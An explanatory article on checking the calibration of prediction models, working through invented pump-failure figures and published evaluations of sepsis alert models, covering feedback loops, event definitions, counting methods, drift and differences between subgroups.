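Staff should write down what counts as a failure before the trial starts, and whoever judges the outcomes shouldn't see the probabilities. A mechanic who knows that a pump was given an 85% chance of failing may be quicker to count a brief stoppage as a failure. The deadline also has to be strict, so a pump that fails on day 31 counts as not having failed for a 30-day prediction.

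Some records will arrive late or never. Dale Luche and colleagues list delayed and uncertain failure records among the problems that occur in factories but not in tidy research data. The utility shouldn't count a pump with no record as a survivor, because that would make the model look as if it overstated the risk. Instead, it can calculate the lowest and highest possible failure rates. Suppose the model gave 60 pumps an 85% chance of failure, the utility lost the records of five, and 39 of the other 55 failed. The failure rate for all 60 must then be between 65% (if none of the five failed) and 73% (if all of them did).

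### Sorting the silent year into groups

Few pumps get exactly the same estimate, so the utility puts similar estimates together. For each group, it compares the average stated probability with the share of pumps that failed. The result is called a reliability table. These are the invented results for the year's 6,000 predictions:

| Average stated probability | Predictions | Expected failures | Actual failures | Failure rate |
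|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,520 | 55 | 72 | 1.3% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 36 | 18% |
| 40% | 140 | 56 | 46 | 33% |
| 60% | 80 | 48 | 44 | 55% |
| 85% | 60 | 51 | 42 | 70% |
| All | 6,000 | 250 | 240 | 4% |

The expected number of failures is the number of predictions multiplied by the average stated probability. The model's probabilities implied 250 failures in total, close to the 240 the utility had. But only 70% of the pumps given an 85% probability of failure failed.

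The total looks right because the model predicted too many failures where its estimates were high and too few where they were low, and these errors nearly cancel out. Among the 480 predictions high enough to trigger an alert, it predicted 195 failures and there were 168. Among the other 5,520, it predicted 55 and there were 72.

A well-calibrated model looks different. Oliveira tested one on 6,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts that had played no part in building it:

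| Stated probability of default | Accounts | Average stated probability | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 1,807 | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| 10% to 20% | 2,186 | 14.2% | 15.4% |
| 20% to 40% | 1,061 | 28.4% | 26.7% |
| Above 40% | 946 | 62.7% | 62.1% |

A lender could reasonably treat these figures as probabilities. Oliveira also tried two standard methods of recalibration, and neither improved them.

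The choice of groups affects which errors a check can reveal. Researchers often use ten groups of equal size, but this works badly when most cases have a low risk. The utility's top group would then contain 600 predictions: all 480 alerts and 120 pumps at around 1%. Its average stated probability would be about 33% and its failure rate about 28%, so the averages would not show the much larger error at 85%. The utility does better with fixed ranges, with one boundary at the 15% alert cut-off. It should choose the ranges before it looks at the outcomes, so that nobody can adjust them to make the model look good or bad.

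Many reports show the same information in a graph called a reliability diagram or calibration plot, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed rate up the side. Points on the diagonal mean that the stated probability matched the observed rate, and points below it mean that the model overstated the risk.

### How much could be luck

Even if 85% were exactly right, the utility wouldn't see exactly 51 failures among 60 pumps. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For a share of cases, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which NIST, the American standards agency, describes in its online statistics handbook:

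(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of predictions in the group, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 42 failures among 60 pumps, r is 0.70 and the interval is (0.7320 ± 0.1203)/1.0640, or 57% to 80%. The stated 85% is outside that range. If 85% were right and the pumps failed independently, the utility would see 42 failures or fewer in only about one of every 400 groups of 60.

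After three months, the evidence was much weaker. The model had given 85% to only 15 pumps, and 11 of them (73%) had failed. That is close to the final figure, but the interval runs from 48% to 89%. The data would have fit both a supplier's claim that the model was fine and a planner's view that 85% really meant 60%.

The other groups fit this pattern less clearly. The intervals for the groups at 20%, 40% and 60% all include the stated figure. The interval for the 1% group is 1.04% to 1.64%, so the model probably understates the risk there, though the interval only narrowly excludes 1%. Even if every stated probability is right, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five intervals will miss the stated figure. That could explain the result for the 1% group, but a result of one in 400 is too unlikely to dismiss this way.

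The formula also treats every prediction as separate evidence, but each of the 500 pumps appears in the log twelve times. A single pump with a faulty sensor could stay at 85% for six months without failing, and would then account for six of the 18 survivors. The interval is therefore somewhat too narrow, and the utility should check how many different pumps are in the top group.

Checking too often also causes false alarms. If planners recalculate the intervals every month and complain to the supplier the first time one excludes the stated figure, their chance of complaining about a good model is far higher than 5%. It is better to set the review dates in advance.

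Some suppliers offer a single p-value from the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead of a table. Van Calster and colleagues call this test outdated. A badly calibrated model can pass if the sample is small, and a well-calibrated one can fail over a trivial error if the sample is very large. The p-value also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### How many cases a check needs

The usual advice is to validate a model on at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015, *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*). The utility's 240 failures meet that standard, but more recent work suggests that the standard can be too low, especially for calibration.

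Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, studied how much the results of small tests vary, using a model that predicts which adults admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They simulated a population in which the model's probabilities were exactly right and ran 100 tests, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a stated risk of 90%, the observed rate of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests. A hospital that ran one such test could easily have concluded that the model's probabilities were badly wrong.

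They then looked at how much the results varied in larger tests:

| Patients per test | Deteriorations | Spread of observed rates between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

These spreads apply to most of the probability range, but the results are less stable at very high probabilities. Riley and colleagues recommend 949 patients for this model because more than doubling that number brings only a small improvement. The right number for another model depends on its base rate, how well it ranks cases and how widely its estimates are spread. Riley and colleagues provide free software to calculate it.

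For the utility, the total number of failures matters less than the number of predictions near the probabilities it will use to make decisions. Estimating a failure rate near 85% to within 10 percentage points takes about 50 predictions, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 200. The model assigns a probability of 85% to only about five pumps a month, so the more precise estimate would take more than three years.

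The utility can get a quicker answer by merging groups. The 60% and 85% groups together contain 140 predictions, with an average stated probability of 71%. Of these, 61% were followed by a failure, with an interval of 53% to 69%, so the overstatement is still visible. However, the merged group no longer shows where the error is largest. Data from other utilities that use the same model on similar pumps would also help.

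Splitting the groups has the opposite effect. Van Calster and colleagues suggest separate checks for important subgroups, and they checked the ovarian tumour model separately for women before and after menopause. The utility might want to compare old and new makes of pump, or predictions with and without a low-confidence flag. But if it split the 60 predictions at 85% in half, and 70% of the pumps in each half failed, the interval for each half would be 52% to 83%. Subgroup checks are worthwhile mainly where there are plenty of cases or a good reason to expect a difference.

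### Measures that average over the whole fleet

Suppliers often reduce a reliability table to one or two numbers. The simplest is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of events that happened divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio above 1 means that the model underestimated the risk overall. The ratio is 240/250, or 0.96, for the pump model and 1.23 for the ovarian tumour model. The pump model's ratio is much closer to 1, but only because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

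Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this cancellation. It takes the gap between the stated and observed rates in each group, ignores whether the gap is positive or negative, and averages the gaps according to the number of predictions in each group. For the pumps, this is:

(5,520 × 0.3 + 200 × 2 + 140 × 7.1 + 80 × 5 + 60 × 15) / 6,000 = 0.7 percentage points

The average error is only 0.7 points because 92% of the predictions are in the lowest group, where the gap is 0.3 points. The 15-point gap at 85% affects 1% of the predictions, so it adds 0.15 points to the average. Among the 480 predictions that would trigger an alert, the average error is 5.6 points. Oliveira warns that a model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in the high-risk range where people make decisions.

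The credit-card model had an ECE of 1.5 points, twice that of the pump model. But in the riskiest tenth of accounts, its predicted probability of default averaged 71.7%, and 69.5% defaulted. A planner would much rather have a model like this one, despite its worse ECE.

ECE also depends on the size of the test. Chance always creates some gaps between stated and observed rates, and because ECE ignores their direction, they add up rather than cancel out. Dale Luche and colleagues found that a neural network's ECE was 1.0 points when they averaged the results from ten batches of about 1,000 cases, but 0.3 when they pooled all the cases first. A buyer can't fairly compare two suppliers' figures without knowing how many cases each supplier used and how it grouped them.

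### The Brier score and the forecaster who always says 4%

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. A pump given an 85% chance of failure adds (0.85 − 1)², or 0.0225, if it fails and (0.85 − 0)², or 0.7225, if it survives. The average score over all 6,000 predictions, treating each prediction as equal to its group's average, is about 0.028.

The utility needs a baseline to interpret that figure. Suppose a forecaster ignores the sensors and gives every pump a 4% risk every month. Like the invented system that gave all ten pumps 20%, this forecaster is calibrated but no help in choosing which pumps to visit. It still does better than the model on both measures above, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 1 and an ECE of 0. But its Brier score is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.038, which is worse than the model's 0.028.

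A standard formula splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated and observed rates, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' failure rates differ from the overall rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
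|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump model | 0.0004 | 0.0111 | 0.0384 | 0.0277 |
| Always 4% | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.0384 |

The pump model has the better Brier score because of its resolution, meaning that it separates pumps with a 1.3% failure rate from pumps with a 70% failure rate. Its calibration errors add only 0.0004 to the score, so if the utility corrected every group perfectly, the score would improve only from 0.0277 to 0.0273. When events are rare, a good Brier score therefore doesn't guarantee that the high probabilities are right.

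The Brier score also depends on the base rate, so staff can't use it to compare models tested on different fleets. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.082 for a model of vehicle maintenance needs, which fell to 0.080 after recalibration. If half the vehicles needed maintenance, 0.082 would be very good, because always saying 50% would score 0.25. If fewer than 9% did, 0.082 would be worse than the score from always stating the base rate.

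Some reports solve this by giving a scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the model's score divided by the score for always predicting the base rate. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that scores the same as the base rate gets 0. The pump model gets 0.28.

### When good rankings come with bad probabilities

Real models sometimes score worse than the base rate. *HEPA* (2026) describes a system that predicts events from sensor readings and other data recorded over time. On a set of weather data in which the event happened 5% of the time, its Brier score was 0.124, worse than the 0.048 it would have scored by always estimating 5%. It also did worse than the base rate on two of the other four datasets. Its resolution was above zero on all five, so the estimates contained useful information. According to the paper, the training method distorted the probabilities by giving extra weight to the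 rarer outcome so that the model would miss fewer cases. On one dataset, recalibration cut the ECE from 27 points to below 5.

Dale Luche and colleagues found something similar in their maintenance benchmark. The methods they tried on its 10,000 simulated records included a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a small neural network. They trained the network once on the original data and once with artificial failures added until half the training cases were failures. These were the results on records that the models hadn't seen in training:

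| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.034 | 5.8 points |
| Neural network | 0.970 | 0.016 | 1.0 points |
| Neural network with artificial failures | 0.964 | 0.033 | 4.2 points |

All three methods ranked the machines extremely well. But stating the base rate of 3.48% for every machine would have given a Brier score of about 0.034, and the random forest's probabilities did no better than that. The artificial failures doubled the neural network's Brier score but barely changed its AUROC.

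Dale Luche and colleagues nevertheless recommend the random forest for decisions that use the probabilities directly, because its reliability diagram looked closer to the diagonal across the whole range, while the plain neural network had larger errors in places. That is possible, since a small ECE can hide errors at high probabilities, as it does for the pumps. But the random forest's Brier score was twice the neural network's, and a few errors in rarely used parts of the range can't outweigh that. On these figures, the plain neural network is the better choice, unless the utility cares only about the range where that network's errors were larger.

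The data are synthetic, so the results are weak evidence of which method will work best on real pumps, but the lesson about training applies more widely. Oliveira also warns that adding or reweighting rare cases can distort probabilities, and recommends checking calibration on data with the same base rate as the cases the model will be used on. A buyer should ask the supplier whether the training data had the same share of failures as the real fleet.

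### Calibration intercept and slope

Two more measures, the calibration intercept and slope, show what kind of error a model makes. Both use odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 80% has odds of 4, for example. Statisticians take the logarithm of the odds and fit a line:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability

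The intercept is the value of a that makes the expected number of events match the actual number when b is fixed at 1. An intercept of 0 is ideal. A negative intercept means the model overstates the risk overall, and a positive one means it understates it. The slope is the value of b when both a and b are allowed to vary. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

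The pump model has an intercept of −0.07 and a slope of 0.86. Its estimates are about right on average but too extreme, which matches the reliability table.

The ovarian tumour model had the opposite problem. Its slope was 0.93, close to ideal, but its intercept was 0.81 because its estimates were too low overall. A model can also have both faults. Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary artery disease model built with data from 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. It had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its estimates were too high and too extreme. Correcting only the intercept would change a stated 50% to 26%.

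Slopes above 1 are less familiar. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for sperm DNA fragmentation* reports a slope of 2.2 for a model tested on 290 men at a second centre. The model's AUROC was 0.945, but it overstated the risk for low-risk men and understated it for high-risk men. A clinic that acted only on high predicted probabilities would have missed some of the men who most needed attention.

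The slope uses all 6,000 pump predictions at once, so it can detect estimates that are too extreme even when each group is small. But it assumes that the error follows a simple curve. The fitted curve turns a stated 85% into 76%, while the actual failure rate was 70%. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model can have a good intercept and slope and still be wrong in part of the range, so the utility should also check the reliability table.

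A poorly calibrated model can still be useful for ranking risk. Pazaras, Siargkas and colleagues (2026), in *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, found a calibration slope of 0.56 and an intercept of −1.83 for their model of diabetes in pregnancy. They advise against using its figures as probabilities and describe it as an exploratory tool for ranking risk. Even that description may be optimistic, because the test included only 160 women and the AUROC was 0.66, with the lower end of its interval at 0.54.

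Good calibration in one place also doesn't guarantee it in another. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after a repair of the aorta. Among the developers' own patients, calibration was almost perfect, with an intercept of 0.005 and a slope of 1.007. At a second hospital, the slope was 0.86, a difference from 1 that could be due to chance, but the intercept was 1.63. With an intercept that high, a stated 20% should have been about 56%. Patients at the second hospital stayed longer on average, and the developers suggest that its care, discharge policies or referrals were different.

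## Why a check against outcomes can mislead

In the utility's silent year, the model gave 60 pumps an 85% probability of failure, and 42 of them failed. In the second year, planners see the estimates and send out crews. The model again gives 60 pumps a probability of 85%. Crews repair 50 of them, and none of those fails within 30 days. Of the 10 that crews leave alone, 7 fail. A reliability table that includes all 60 pumps will show 7 failures, or 12%, beside a stated probability of 85%.

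The table is misleading because it counts the 50 repaired pumps as ones that would have kept running without repair. The model hasn't become worse. If the utility recalibrated it to match the table, its 85% estimates would become 12%, which is below the 15% alert cut-off. Crews would stop visiting the riskiest pumps, and about 70% of those pumps would fail.

Hospitals have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure stays up and the warning looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates this effect. When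 a model's alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its measured positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) was about 65% below the true value, although the model had not changed. Its measured sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) was about 40% below the true value.

### Working out what would have happened

A silent trial avoids the problem, but its results describe the fleet as it was that year. An organisation that already relies on a model may also be unable to hide its predictions from staff again. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested a new version of a sepsis model in four American health systems. They considered a silent side-by-side test of the old and new versions ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

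Planners could limit the check to the 10 pumps that crews left alone. Their 70% failure rate matches the rate in the silent year, but ten pumps are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% interval runs from 40% to 89%). Crews also chose which pumps to leave. If they skipped the ones that sounded healthy, the other 50 were probably in worse condition, and more than 70% would have failed without a repair.

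The utility could instead pick a few pumps at random and withhold their estimates from the planners. This removes the crews' choice from the comparison. Ansari and colleagues point out, however, that withholding warnings in a hospital may put patients at risk once doctors have come to rely on them. The utility could withhold estimates only for pumps with a standby, where a failure would only mean a repair. The result would then apply only to those pumps, and at 10 cases a year, it would take five years to collect the 50 or so needed for a reasonably precise failure rate.

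Crews can also keep the parts they remove, so that a mechanic who doesn't know the estimates can examine each one and judge whether it would have lasted the month. This gives the utility evidence from every repair without letting any pump fail. Timing is hard to judge, though, since a cracked bearing might run for another week or another year. The utility could test the mechanic's judgement on parts from pumps whose remaining life it already knows. Doctors can't use this method for sepsis, because they have no removed part to examine when a case never develops.

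Ansari and colleagues propose a calculation that adds the prevented events back in. Suppose earlier records show that a repair lowers the chance of failure for pumps like these by 70 percentage points. The 50 repairs then prevented about 35 failures. Adding the 7 failures that happened gives 42 out of 60, or 70%. The result depends on the estimated effect of a repair. That estimate has to come from comparing repaired and unrepaired pumps that were otherwise alike, and no test can prove that they were. The published method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would need more work to suit pumps that get a new estimate every month.

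Ansari and colleagues warn that adding "crew visited" to the model as an input can make the problem worse. Crews tend to visit pumps in poor condition, so the model may estimate a higher risk for pumps that have been visited.

If staff repair only the pumps that have an alert, the utility can still check its low estimates against outcomes, because pumps without an alert fail at the same rate as they would have without the model.

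### When acting on a prediction brings it about

Staff can also make a prediction come true. If the utility stops servicing pumps with high risk estimates because it plans to replace them, more of them will fail, and the model will look accurate.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical case from cancer care. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then reserves treatment for the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

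Some invented numbers show what a check would find:

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The model's ranking has improved even though twenty more patients have died. The AUROC can also fall when a model helps patients, because extra treatment that works for the sickest patients moves their outcomes closer to everyone else's. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would therefore keep the harmful policy and drop the helpful one.

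A calibration check would at least show that something had changed, since patients with a stated 40% chance of survival now survive only 20% of the time. But good calibration doesn't prove success either. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after staff start using it has either left their decisions unchanged or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. The proof covers a simple setting, with two groups of patients and an old policy of treating everybody or nobody, but the reasoning is easy to apply to pumps. If 70% of the pumps at 85% still failed after crews began repairing them, the repairs would not be preventing failures.

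Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical rule for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Under the rule, doctors don't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. Developers then retrain the model on these deaths, and it predicts a 0% chance for the next such patient. If ECMO improves enough that it could save these patients, nobody will find out, because none of them receive it.

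*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving outcomes less weight in retraining if earlier predictions influenced them. It also suggests that cases in which doctors treated patients despite a prediction that they would do poorly are valuable, because they show what treatment can do. Without such cases, we learn nothing from even a correct prediction. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) counts a prediction as self-fulfilling even if it changes only how an outcome comes about. For example, a patient who would have died anyway may die after doctors withdraw treatment, and staff then can't tell from the record whether the prediction was right.

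The most reliable way to test whether a model helps is to compare outcomes with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing how their patients do. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that this is the best standard, but note that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients and the model may have changed. A utility could run the same test more cheaply by giving the list to randomly chosen depots and comparing their failures with those at the other depots.

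### Events that staff record only where they look

Suppose 10% of the utility's pumps have a hidden seal leak that crews can find only by opening the pump. The model's alerts are unrelated to these leaks. Crews open the 40 pumps with alerts and find 4 leaks. Nobody opens the other 460 pumps, so their 46 leaks go unrecorded. If the utility counts leaks as failures, every recorded leak will have come after an alert, and the model will appear to have a sensitivity of 100% even though it did no better than chance.

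Hospital records of sepsis have a similar weakness, because there is no single test for it. Researchers usually identify cases from the care patients received. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a laboratory culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs had begun to fail. This leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would make the patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests this effect was small. But the hospitals already used alerts from the old model, so the comparison doesn't measure how much alerts in general affect the record.

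Epic Systems released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was only 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

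Some of the model's apparent skill came from the doctors. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the same version on 77,582 stays and varied which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
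| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. A model that uses these orders as inputs can raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspects sepsis, and that doesn't help the doctor. Before staff had placed any of these orders, the first version of Epic's model ranked patients no better than chance. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

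One such study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, doubt that figure because the study took its sepsis cases from billing codes. If alerts make staff look harder for sepsis, they will record more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases will fall even if the alerts save no lives.

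The second version, which Epic released in 2022, seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUROC fell by only about 0.02 or 0.03 when Wong and colleagues excluded scores from after the first antibiotic, culture or lactate order. Lactate is a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC didn't drop for scores before cultures or antibiotics under the sepsis definition used to train the model, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores before the first lactate test. The model may therefore still get some of its information from doctors.

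### What counts as an event

Part of the argument over the first version was about how to define sepsis. According to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, the developer, Epic, had put the model's performance at 77–83%, while the Michigan team put it at 63%. Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received, and the Michigan team used criteria from American health agencies. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

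Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition matters. They ran the second version silently for almost six months in a Massachusetts health system, then checked the same scores for 198,494 hospital visits against three official definitions. The last column uses cut-offs that balance missed cases against false alarms:

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
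| Sepsis-3 (research) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reports) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health statistics) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A supplier would choose SEP-1 to report a higher AUROC, or Sepsis-3 to have more of the alerts counted as right. The hospital's nurses would get the same alerts under either definition.

An organisation can also change its definition without noticing. If the utility's new maintenance software logs every brief stoppage as a failure, the recorded failure rate will rise even if the pumps work as well as before. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, report that a model of prostate cancer risk understated the risk for later patients, possibly for a similar reason. Doctors had begun taking 12 tissue samples per biopsy instead of six, and pathologists had changed how they graded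 the results.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

A model that updates its score every 15 minutes can produce hundreds of scores for one patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much the result depends on what researchers count. They silently tested the second version of the sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, with an alert cut-off of 25.

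First, the researchers counted each stay once. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. By this count, 14.5% of alerts were right and the AUROC was 0.86. Then they assessed every patient each hour, checking the highest score from the previous two hours against whether sepsis began in the next eight. Only about 4% of these alerts were right, and the AUROC was 0.62. This meant about 24 false alerts for every right one, compared with 6 under the first method.

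The difference comes from whether we count patients or alerts. Suppose 100 patients on a ward each have an alert at ten hourly checks, and 15 of them develop sepsis. If we count patients, the alerts are right for 15 of the 100, or 15%. If we count alerts, there are 1,000, and only those in the eight hours before sepsis begins are right. Suppose each sepsis patient has three of these. Then 45 of the 1,000 alerts are right, or 4.5%.

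Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The figure per patient suits a decision made once per stay, such as whether to put someone on a watch list. The figure per check is closer to the experience of a nurse who gets an alert and wants to know whether this patient is about to become seriously ill. Wong and colleagues found the same pattern. Between 13% and 26% of alerts were right when judged per stay, but only 3% to 5% were right when judged by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours.

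The AUROC per stay is harder to defend. Tuttle and colleagues point out that it uses the time sepsis began to choose which score to count, and nobody at the bedside knows that time. It also ignores false alerts that sepsis patients had earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alert because they typically went home within five hours, while those with sepsis typically stayed almost a week.

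Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts, and they recommend it. But in Tuttle and colleagues' test, the same rule cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alert could mute a later one just before sepsis began. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting on.

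The utility has to make the same choice between counting pumps and counting monthly predictions. If a pump has an alert for six months in a row and fails in the sixth, the model was right on one pump out of one, or on one prediction out of six. Planners decide each month whether to send a crew, so they need the monthly count.

### Drift

A model can pass every check and then become less accurate because the world has changed, which is called drift. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a sepsis algorithm whose predictive value fell significantly as the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. Changes in treatment can also cause drift. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a model of heart and metabolic disease that overstated the risk for later patients, partly because more of them were taking statins and drugs for high blood pressure.

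AUROC is a poor way to detect drift because it measures only ranking. A hot summer could double every pump's risk of failure without changing the AUROC. Each week, Dutta and colleagues checked the AUROC and how many alerts were right at different sensitivities. They found no drift, but they didn't track calibration by week.

Outcomes also take time to become known. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning, such as survival to day 5 for a model that predicts survival to day 30. The utility could count failures in the first week after each prediction and investigate if the count rose.

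*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American medical regulator had a plan for monitoring them after launch. *SMART* (2026), a proposed format for documenting medical AI, includes an example plan in which staff review calibration and each subgroup's AUROC every quarter. They retest the model if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the event's frequency shifts by more than 10%.

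A trigger like that needs careful wording. The utility has about 60 failures a quarter. If 10% means a relative change, 67 failures would trigger a new test, and chance alone would trigger one in about four quarters out of ten. If it means ten percentage points, the failure rate could rise from 4% to almost 14% without triggering one.

Fewer failures among pumps with alerts could mean that crews are preventing them, or that the model has drifted and now overstates the risk. The pumps without alerts can help staff tell which. If their failure rate has risen from 1.3% to 3%, repairs to pumps with alerts can't explain the rise, and the utility should look for a change in the fleet, the sensors or the way staff record failures.

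### Averages that hide a hospital or an age group

An estimate can be right on average but far off for some cases. For example, in the invented group of 100 pumps with an estimate of 85%, those that ran smoothly failed only 48% of the time.

The largest test of the second Epic model found big differences between hospitals. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. For each one, they found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

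| Health system | AUROC | Score needed | Alerts that were right, per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. But if Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its alerts at that site were not the most reliable, because sepsis was rarest there.

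The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the developer advises against using scores that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, so it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all cases.

Michigan and Oregon supplied data from large referral hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker and more of them develop sepsis after admission. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a similar result for the earlier model. Across nine hospitals, that model did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses were more common. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems.

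Age makes a similar difference within a single health system. When Tuttle and colleagues counted by stay, the AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. Among patients without sepsis, 32% of those over 69 had a false alert, compared with 0.8% of those under 34. The overall AUROC is higher because it includes many easy comparisons, such as an 80-year-old with sepsis against a healthy 25-year-old, which don't arise on a ward full of older patients.

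Dutta and colleagues' results show the same effect. In two-thirds of the visits they studied, people went to an emergency department and then home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 rather than 0.89. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards should ask for results from ward patients.

### Adjust the figures or find the cause

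Researchers disagree about what to do first when a check shows that a model's probabilities are wrong. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on calibration, recommend considering an update to the model whenever its predictions are poorly calibrated in a new setting. Swaminathan and colleagues argue that adjusting a model without asking why its probabilities are wrong, which they call "reflexive recalibration", can do harm.

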